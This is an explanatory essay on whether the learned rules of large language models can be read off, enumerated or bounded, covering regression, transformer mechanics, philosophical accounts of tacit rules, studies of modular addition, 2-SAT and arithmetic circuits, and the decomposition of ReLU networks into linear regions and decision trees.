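# What the learned rules of very large neural networks can and cannot be decomposed into

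## What a regression equation shows and what a large language model is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets their values. Interpretability research tries to find out what such a program has learned and how it arrives at its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the reason for this research: people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

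The usual contrast is with regression, a statistical method that fits an equation to past cases in order to predict new ones. Suppose that an estate agent fits one to a town's past sales and obtains:

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × area − 1,000 × age

Area runs from 30 to 200 square metres and age from 0 to 100 years. Each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price and each year subtracts 1,000, whatever the value of the other input. The only other term is a constant of 50,000. The predicted price is therefore highest for the largest and newest home, at 50,000 + 400,000 − 0 = 450,000, and lowest for the smallest and oldest, at 50,000 + 60,000 − 100,000 = 10,000. These two calculations give the limits for every home within the permitted ranges, so there is no need to check each one.

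These are three different tasks, and we can test whether any other model allows each one. Reading off means seeing from a model's written form how an input affects the output. Enumerating means listing every term or part of the computation. Bounding means deriving a limit on the output that holds for every permitted input. A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, a table of a million homes and their prices is easy to list, and its highest and lowest prices bound the output, but it doesn't show how area affects price.

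Being able to read a regression equation has practical consequences. According to Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, trained its credit models with a form of regression and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs include a borrower's debt ratio. A borrower who knows this can improve the ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, without becoming more likely to repay.

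### Where regressions turn opaque

The house equation is easy to interpret, but even short equations are harder to interpret when their inputs move together. Suppose every home in the sales records has exactly one room per 25 square metres. Then 2,000 × area, 50,000 × rooms, and 1,000 × area + 25,000 × rooms all give identical predictions, so we can't determine from the records whether the coefficient on area should be 2,000, zero, or 1,000. This is why *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, lists uncorrelated inputs as a condition for the ordinary reading of coefficients. When inputs are correlated, we can still follow the equation's arithmetic, but we can't rely on a coefficient alone to support a claim about homes.

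Lipton gives a medical example of the same problem. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He also describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have removed the treatment that produced it.

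Interactions cause a different problem, because they make the effect of one variable depend on the value of another. If we add the term 5 × area × age to the house equation, large homes hold their value better. A year of age then takes 850 off the price of a 30-square-metre home and nothing off a 200-square-metre one. The equation still contains the coefficient of −1,000, but by itself that number now describes the effect of age only for a home with no floor area.

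A regression equation can also be too long for a person to read. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairwise products, more than anyone can hold in mind, though a computer can still enumerate them in a moment. If the equation has no interactions, a program can also find an upper bound on the output by choosing the end of each input's range that gives the larger term and adding up the results. Interactions make this harder because the best end for one input depends on the others, and 1,000 inputs give 2^1,000 combinations of ends to consider.

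### Lipton's distinctions

In his essay, Lipton objected that machine-learning researchers often called linear models (such as the house equation) interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable without defining "interpretable". He divided transparency, which means understanding how a model works, into three properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch in a decision tree stands for "patients with blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training works well in practice, though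 researchers did not understand why.

Reading off is close to decomposability, and a person must be able to list a model's steps before simulating it. Bounding has no counterpart in Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by the scheme's three properties. Some later writers arrange these properties in levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), for example, treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too simple, because a network of five neurons is small enough to work through by hand, but its training may still lack any guarantee of a unique result.

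Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He granted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argued that human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) goes further and calls the label "intrinsically interpretable" inaccurate and often misleading for regressions, since an equation that is plain to a specialist may be nearly a black box to a lay user. The same paper still treats the coefficients as a full description of the model. This is true of a regression of any length, but a neural network's weights also specify everything it computes, so completeness of description does not distinguish the two.

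### How a transformer computes its output

The difference lies in what the program does with the weights. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, or close variants of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is a good example because the paper gives its dimensions. GPT-3 is old for the field, but its basic design is still in use. The recent open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) use what the report calls the established transformer architecture, with some modifications.

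The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *History, Development, and Principles of Large Language Models* (2024), and the model accepts up to 2,048 at once. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers whose length, 12,288 in GPT-3, is called the model's width. The program adds a second vector to it for the token's position in the text.

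The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers takes its input from the stream and adds two vectors to it, one from its attention heads and one from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). No layer overwrites the stream, so the final vector at any position is the starting vector plus 192 additions. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed.

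Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Take the words "Anna gave Ben the book because she". At "she", a head multiplies the stream by learned weights to produce a query of 128 numbers. At that position and each earlier one, it produces a key and a value, also of 128 numbers each. The head then does the following:

1. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each position.
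2. It converts the scores into positive proportions that sum to 1.
3. It mixes the values in those proportions, converts the mixture back to 12,288 numbers and adds it to the stream at "she".

If "Anna" gets a proportion of 0.9, most of what the head adds at "she" comes from "Anna". In regression terms, the proportions are coefficients that depend on the input text, so the same head can link different words in every sentence. Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 heads in parallel, and in alternate layers a sparse pattern limits them mostly to nearby tokens.

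The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which is very nearly a regression equation. A neuron multiplies each of the 12,288 numbers in the (rescaled) stream by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. A fixed function then bends the result, leaving large positive totals almost unchanged and bringing strongly negative ones to about zero. This gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the neuron's output vector, which has 12,288 weights of its own, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The bend lets a neuron contribute heavily in one text and almost nothing in the next, and without it the whole MLP would reduce to one linear equation.

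After the last layer, the program multiplies the final vector by another table of weights and gets one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose score is 2 points above another's gets about 7.4 times its probability. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the whole computation again.

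Training uses the same prediction task. The training program takes a passage, has the model assign probabilities for each next token, and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty, and moves all the weights a little that way. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, or roughly 100,000 rounds of adjustment. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about France. Whatever rules the finished model follows are tacit, meaning that its weights carry them out but they are not written down anywhere. Developers of current models add further training, such as reinforcement learning, which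 rewards whole answers, but this also adjusts the weights without stating any rules.

### The three tests on GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. According to its published dimensions, the MLP in each layer is four times as wide as the stream, which gives 49,152 neurons per layer and 4,718,592 in the whole model. Each neuron has 12,288 incoming weights and 12,288 outgoing ones, so the neurons account for about 116 billion parameters, two-thirds of the total. The 9,216 attention heads hold about 58 billion, and most of the small remainder is the vocabulary table.

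Simulation by hand is infeasible. Computing the probabilities for a single next token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, and a person doing one every second would need about 5,500 years. Lipton allows "reasonable time" to vary by a few orders of magnitude, but even extending it from a minute to a year would leave the job thousands of times too long.

Reading off fails for a reason that has less to do with size. Nearly all the weights act on intermediate quantities that have no names. In the house equation, the coefficient 2,000 multiplies the area, whereas the weights of a neuron in layer 50 multiply 12,288 unnamed numbers, each the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. The original inputs are readable because they are words. Lipton counts this as an advantage of neural networks over regressions that run on heavily engineered inputs. He is right about the inputs, but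 the advantage does not extend to the intermediate quantities.

A large language model can be enumerated in a trivial sense, because its file of weights is a complete list. In the house equation, though, the list of coefficients is also a list of effects, since each coefficient acts in one place and no other term changes its effect. A weight in an early layer of GPT-3 changes the stream for every layer above it, and the size and direction of its effect depend on the rest of the text. The 4.7 million neurons would make a far shorter list if each stood for one recognisable thing, but many may not, because a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This hypothesis is known as superposition.

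Softmax gives a trivial bound for GPT-3 and any other model that uses it, because it keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A useful bound would be something like "the probability of this token stays below one in a million for every text of this kind". The number of possible texts of 2,048 tokens has more than 9,600 digits, so nobody can check them one by one. The shortcut for the house equation doesn't work either, because tokens have no high or low end and the effect of each depends on its neighbours.

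### The size of current models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have grown well past GPT-3. *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. A year earlier, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 1 trillion parameters for its predecessor, with 32 billion active. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), and the Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion with 33 billion active. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size as K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

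The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small router with learned weights scores the experts for each token and sends the token through only the few that score highest.

Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, 92 of which have experts, and 3,072 hidden units in each expert. The selectable experts therefore contain about 253 million neurons (92 × 896 × 3,072), more than fifty times GPT-3's count. The 16 experts selected for a token in one layer have 49,152 neurons, the same number as one layer of GPT-3. Two further experts run for every token.

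K3 also departs from the plain transformer in ways that affect how it can be decomposed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) indicates, based on the released configuration, that 69 of K3's 93 layers use a kind of attention that compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. GPT-3's layers simply add to the stream, but K3 has a mechanism that retrieves selectively from earlier layers, according to Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026), so its final vector can't be described as a plain sum of additions.

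Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be enormous while the path from its root to any one leaf stays short, and he suggested judging the size of a model separately from the work of a single prediction. K3 has 27 times as many parameters as it uses for one prediction. Someone following that prediction could ignore most of the experts but would still have 104 billion parameters to examine. Describing the model's rules for all texts would require every expert, as well as the router's rule for choosing among them, which is also learned in training.

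## When a network has a rule it never states

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" behaves as if it follows a rule about where the tower is. Its weights contain no sentence stating that rule, so it's unclear in what sense the model has it. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because different rules can fit the same behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might use the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils would distinguish those two rules, but wouldn't show what inside the network produces the answer.

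Philosophers say that a system conforms to a rule when its outputs are the ones the rule would give. This is the weakest relation a system can have to a rule. Explicit knowledge is much stronger. An expert system has it because programmers write the rules into a database, and the program looks up the relevant rule each time it answers. Tacit knowledge lies in between. The rule is not written in the system, but it describes the internal structure that causes the system's behaviour.

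### A language of a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans used a tiny language to explain the difference. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one of each, which gives 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

At least two theories can describe what a speaker of this language knows. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has 20 axioms, one for each word, and a single rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so a speaker who understands all 100 conforms to both. W. V. Quine had used this kind of situation against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one set of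 rules the right one if speakers can't state any rules and several sets fit everything they say.

Evans answered by looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability. Suppose we add an eleventh name, "k", and teach someone the sentence "Fk". A speaker who works word by word will then understand the other nine sentences about k without further teaching, whereas a speaker who has learned each sentence separately will need nine more lessons. If an injury makes the word-by-word speaker forget "a", that speaker can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John, whereas an injury can make the other speaker lose "Fa" but keep "Ga".

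The same method can detect smaller differences, such as whether the rule of combination is a separate part of the speaker's mind or each predicate carries its own instructions for combining with names. In the first case, but not the second, an injury to a single part could destroy all 100 sentences and leave the individual words intact.

### Davies's condition and language models

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a condition on a system's internal mechanisms, which he called causal systematicity, and applied it to neural networks in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). A system is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if one internal mechanism helps to produce every output that fits the pattern. For questions that depend on the location of the Eiffel Tower, a network meets the condition if the same mechanism helps to produce every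 answer. A network that has memorised each answer separately fails the condition, even if its answers are the same. Altering the networks internally reveals the difference, because changing the shared mechanism affects all the answers, while changing a memorised entry affects only one.

Davies set two other conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, as words do. The inputs must also share a physical property that causes the system to send them all to the same mechanism. He called this property syntactic, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

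Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could satisfy this last condition. In these networks, a pattern of activity across many units stands for a word, and the pattern shifts with the context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns for "coffee", so those patterns may share no property that could trigger a common mechanism. He concluded that descriptions of a network's tacit rules are only approximately true.

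Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. Budding's weaker version requires only that similar inputs occupy neighbouring regions of the vector space and that this leads the model to process them in the same way.

The design of GPT-3 partly supports this reply. Apart from an adjustment for position, the token "coffee" starts with the same vector in every text, so all texts that contain it share a property before context changes the representation. However, sharing tokens is different from sharing a meaning. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars" refer to the same thing with mostly different tokens, so the model can only bring them together in later layers. Nearby vectors also don't guarantee common treatment. "Paris" and "London" are similar words, but a model that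 names the country each city is in must give different answers for them. Nearby vectors make a common mechanism possible, but we need other evidence to show that one exists.

Budding takes this evidence from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in early language models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they changed the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new location for reworded prompts too, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. We would expect roughly this result from a change to a shared mechanism.

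Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases, or changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer where the tracing method had located the fact. This is a serious problem for Budding's reading, because an edit can change the answers to all the paraphrases at a point their processing passes through, even if the original fact was not stored at that single point.

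But if the evidence were conclusive, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be one rule that governs many sentences, like Evans's axiom for "a". A model could have millions of such rules, each meeting Davies's condition, and its behaviour would still have no short description. Whether a network's rules cause its behaviour is a separate question from how many rules it has.

### Modular addition

Researchers have found very short rules in some small networks trained on a single task. The best-known example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count starts again at 113.

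Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task for *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network had fewer than 250,000 parameters and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After enough training, it could also add the pairs it hadn't seen, and the researchers worked out how from its weights and activations.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. It places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The vector for a contains the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two inputs by means of a school trigonometry identity:

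cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. With both values, the last layer can give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies, including 14 and 35. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total falls well short of the correct answer's.

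The formula accounts for about 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly.

The network's training history resembles Evans's contrast between the two speakers. Early on, the network had memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. The circular structure then grew gradually while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Tests on the training pairs alone would have shown no change, although the network had gone from a list of memorised answers to a general rule.

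Two networks can also learn different general rules for the same task. Ziming Zhong and colleagues trained networks on a clock with 59 hours for *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Some used the procedure above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used a procedure called the Pizza, which begins with the average of the two points on the circle. The coordinates of this midpoint are:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

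The part in brackets gives the direction of the midpoint, from which the network can compute the sum. The factor in front is the midpoint's signed distance from the centre. If a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives very little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The strength of a Pizza network's scores therefore depends on the difference between a and b. This isn't true of a Clock network, although both kinds give correct answers.

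Small changes to a network's width or its use of attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect procedures in parallel. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since argued that the different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, whether two networks have the same rule depends partly on how detailed the description of the rule is.

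### The 2-SAT network and its axioms

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) studied a problem from logic called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Setting x0 to true and the other two variables to false makes this formula true.

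The researchers generated a million formulas that have a solution and a million that don't, each with ten clauses and at most five variables. They used 60% of these to train a small transformer with two blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP. According to their analysis, the first block turns the text of the formula into a representation of its clauses. The second block then tries possible assignments of true and false to the variables and checks whether any of them satisfies all the clauses. Attention patterns were enough to explain the first block, but to explain the second, the researchers had to fit decision trees to the network's internal activity.

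Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so it is practical to check them all. Computer scientists know much faster methods for 2-SAT, which would give the same answers on formulas this small. Those methods remain practical on larger formulas, but checking every assignment does not, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, and 50 variables have more than a quadrillion. Someone who saw only correct answers on small formulas might wrongly conclude that the network has a general method.

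How can we tell whether an explanation like this is right? Palumbo and colleagues treat the explanation as a second program, with steps that line up with the network's layers or blocks. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the symbols the explanation uses, such as a list of clauses, and another set translates the symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to pass four tests, which the paper states as axioms:

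1. **Prefix equivalence.** Run the explanation from the beginning up to any step. Its symbols should match the translated activations at the same point in the network.
2. **Component equivalence.** Give a single step of the explanation the translated activations that enter the corresponding part of the network. The two outputs should match after translation.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Replace the first part of the network with the explanation, up to any step, and let the network finish the computation. Its answer should stay the same.
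4. **Component replaceability.** Replace just one part of the network with the matching step. Again, the answer should stay the same.

An explanation passes with error ε (epsilon) if it passes each of these tests on at least a proportion 1 − ε of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Researchers estimate ε by running the tests on a sample of inputs and counting the failures.

Whole sequences of steps need testing even after each step has been tested individually, because small errors can accumulate. If each step fails on at most 1% of inputs, two steps in a row can fail on up to 2%. A 96-step explanation of GPT-3 could fail on up to 96%, so 99% accuracy at each step would guarantee only 4% accuracy overall. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence Nanda's team gave for the modular addition network covered individual parts but not sequences. They applied the axioms to that network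 as well as to their own, and report evidence that both explanations satisfy the axioms.

Researchers can use the axioms only to check an explanation that somebody has already found. The axioms also don't cover whether a person can understand the explanation, which Palumbo and colleagues consider too subjective to formalise. In both examples, the researchers had an unusual advantage because each network did only one task and the correct answers followed from a rule that people already knew.

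### How language models add

A language model picks up arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, using weights that also serve many other purposes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers found that a small share of the neurons did most of the computation. In the smaller Llama model, this was about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Most of them responded to a simple numerical pattern and raised the scores of the answers that fitted it. One, for example, responded when the result was between 150 and 180. No single neuron of this kind can identify the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of answers that end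 in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both. If a third neuron raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 has the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because the rules of thumb work side by side with no fixed order. They tested the idea by switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem. This reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

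In Evans's terms, the bag of heuristics is neither a list of separate answers nor a compact theory. Each heuristic applies to many problems, so the model isn't just recalling memorised sums, but it has no single procedure that it follows from start to finish. A neuron label such as "responds when the result is between 150 and 180" describes when the neuron is active, but not how the model combined 226 and 68 to get an approximate result.

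In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark offer an account of this missing step. They asked GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered about 80%, 77% and 98% of the problems correctly. They found that the models represent each number as a position on a helix. One component of the position grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Describing the position takes nine values, one for the steady component and two for each circle.

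To add 37 and 45 with this representation, a model could add their angles, as the modular addition network does. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 37 is at 252° and 45 is at 180°. The total is 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of numbers that end in 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 133.2° and 162°, which add up to 295.2°. That is the position of both 82 and 182, but the steady component can distinguish them.

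Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this account by replacing the models' activations with points on the fitted helix, which preserved much of the original activations' effect. However, they couldn't isolate the computation that turns the two input helices into the helix for the sum, so there is weaker evidence for how the models add numbers than for how they represent them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. A neuron active only near one point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers will look like a detector for a final digit, and one that responds to part of the steady component will look like a detector for a range. The heuristics may therefore be how the helix appears when neurons are examined individually. Anthropic's researchers found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku,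 where one path estimates the size of a sum and another determines its last digit.

The rules we list for a model depend on how we describe it. If the helix account of GPT-J's addition is complete, a few formulas can replace a long list of heuristics. But adding angles exactly would always give the right sum, and GPT-J gets about one in five sums wrong. A full account would also have to predict those errors, which may require describing individual neurons.

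### The argument from exceptions

A network could, in principle, discover a short, correct rule for addition, but no one knows of such a rule for most of what language models do. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that attempts to reverse-engineer large models will probably fail for this reason. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. They add that if someone could, this would suggest that a far smaller model could do the same job.

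They also quote a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about programs that detect pedestrians in images. Hinton said that if simple rules could do this, people would have solved the problem long ago. On this view, much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation has to leave out those cases, which are often the ones where a system does something dangerous.

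A model's size alone is weak evidence that its rule is complex. The modular addition network has over 200,000 parameters, but one line of code can do its job perfectly. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short explanation would let us build a smaller program, and in this case it does. Training doesn't search for the shortest program, so a large network may have learned a short rule.

The argument is stronger for factual knowledge. No general principle implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a model that answers questions about a million such facts needs to store something for each. A full description of the model would therefore have to be long, but it may still be readable, just as a telephone directory is long but anyone can look up an entry.

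Hinton's pedestrian example is a harder case than the directory. Judging whether a blurred shape is a person may depend on hundreds of weak clues whose importance varies with the others. AI Frontiers compares this to a driver who picks one parking space over the next and can't say why. If most of a model's judgements are like this, we might not be able to understand its parts one by one, even with a complete list of them.

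The axioms for the 2-SAT network don't remove this worry, because they measure error over a whole distribution of inputs. Suppose an explanation of a language model achieved an ε of 0.1%, far better than anyone has managed. It could still be wrong about every request in some dangerous category if that category made up less than one request in a thousand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reasons for more hope. They point out that a network can generalise to new data only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from. In their view, a successful model must therefore contain structure that allows a shorter description of its behaviour than a list of all its answers. They count an explanation as faithful if its intermediate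 steps, and not only its final outputs, match the model's.

This argument establishes that there is something to find, but not that it is small or that people could understand it. Ten thousand overlapping heuristics could also generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge in a footnote that models may sometimes rely on memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics", but maintain that at least some models have learned genuine algorithms.

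Models might also use concepts that no human could grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Budding similarly allows that a structure could guide a model's behaviour but have no meaningful description, even in principle. Researchers could then reverse engineer the cause of an answer without learning what rule it follows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that such obstacles are limited. Its strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. The weak version holds this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument for either version, and they ask other researchers to define the terms and look for proofs or refutations.

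The missing definitions matter because the conjecture covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", and nobody has yet said which systems belong to it. Until someone does, the conjecture's defenders could answer any counterexample by placing it outside the class. The word "most" is also a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained as one possible measure, but common cases dominate that figure. The weak version could therefore be true by this measure even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the rare cases have no explanation we could use.

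## Writing the network out exactly, or replacing it with extracted rules

Since a neural network's weights specify everything it computes, we can always write the network as an exact equation. Such an equation can be hard to interpret even for a network with two inputs and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-3's neurons use a smoother version of this function. If x1 is 7 and x2 is 2, the neurons output 5 and 0, so y is 5. If the inputs are swapped, the neurons output 0 and 5, and y is still 5. The network computes |x1 − x2|, the distance between its inputs.

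When x1 is larger, only the left-hand neuron is on (its output is above zero), and the equation reduces to y = x1 − x2. When x2 is larger, only the right-hand neuron is on, and y = x2 − x1. These two areas are called linear regions. Within each one, the network is an ordinary regression equation, so we can see that increasing x1 raises the output in the first region and lowers it in the second.

A single linear regression can't represent both regions. Suppose we fit one to the network's outputs on pairs of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each pair has a mirror image on the other side of the midpoint with the same output. For example, (7, 2) and (3, 8) both give 5. These mirror images cancel any linear trend between either input and the output, so the regression gives both inputs a coefficient of zero and predicts the average distance, 3.33, for every pair. Someone who read the coefficients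 would conclude that neither input matters, even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

### Linear regions and decision trees

Any network of ReLU neurons divides into linear regions like this. Once we know which neurons are on, a network with one hidden layer reduces to

y = W₂AW₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights and A is a table that keeps the neurons that are on and replaces the others with zero. In the example, W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₂ is (1, 1). If only the left-hand neuron is on, the product W₂AW₁ is (1, −1), which are the coefficients of x1 − x2. Deeper networks need more multiplications, but these also collapse into one set of coefficients for each on-off pattern.

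The difficulty is the number of patterns. N neurons have up to 2^N of them, which for only 60 neurons is more than 10^18. Real networks may use far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a limit on the average number of regions in networks with random weights. Per unit of volume in the space of inputs, it is at most

(T × N)^n / n!

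where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on how the weights are distributed. The number of neurons is no longer in the exponent, and the number of layers doesn't appear separately at all.

Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in networks that were learning to classify images of handwritten digits. They took flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through two training images, and found about N²/2 regions per slice for a network of N neurons, or 1,800 for 60 neurons. The number changed little during training, even with random data, which a network can only memorise and for which extra regions would be useful.

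These low counts apply to two-dimensional slices. A digit image has 784 pixels, and when a network has more inputs than neurons, the theorem's limit goes back to 2^N. The theorem therefore guarantees a short list of regions only for networks with few inputs. GPT-3 has 12,288 input numbers per token, and the theorem doesn't cover attention.

A decision tree can represent the regions exactly. Each level tests whether one neuron is on, each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to one on-off pattern, and the leaf holds the equation for that region. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) presented this equivalence for networks in general, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feed-forward ReLU networks. The tree is usually much longer to write out than the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019)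 showed that, in a related type of network whose output is constant within each region, M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. If we ignored attention and gave GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons ReLU functions, the number of leaves in the full tree for a single token position could be 1.4 million digits long.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree smaller by building only the branches that the training data reach. For a 12-neuron network that had learned |x|, the absolute value of a number, the tree had 39 nodes. Three would be enough, one to test whether x is negative and two for the answers. The other 36 reflect how this particular network computes |x|. For a 96-neuron network that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land, the tree had 7,638,684 nodes.

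The nodes are also hard to read individually, because each one tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. Monke and colleagues accept that a person can't interpret such a tree without simplifying it further. If a new input produces a pattern that didn't occur in the training data, the tree has no branch for it, and the program has to build one from the network's weights.

### Paths through a transformer

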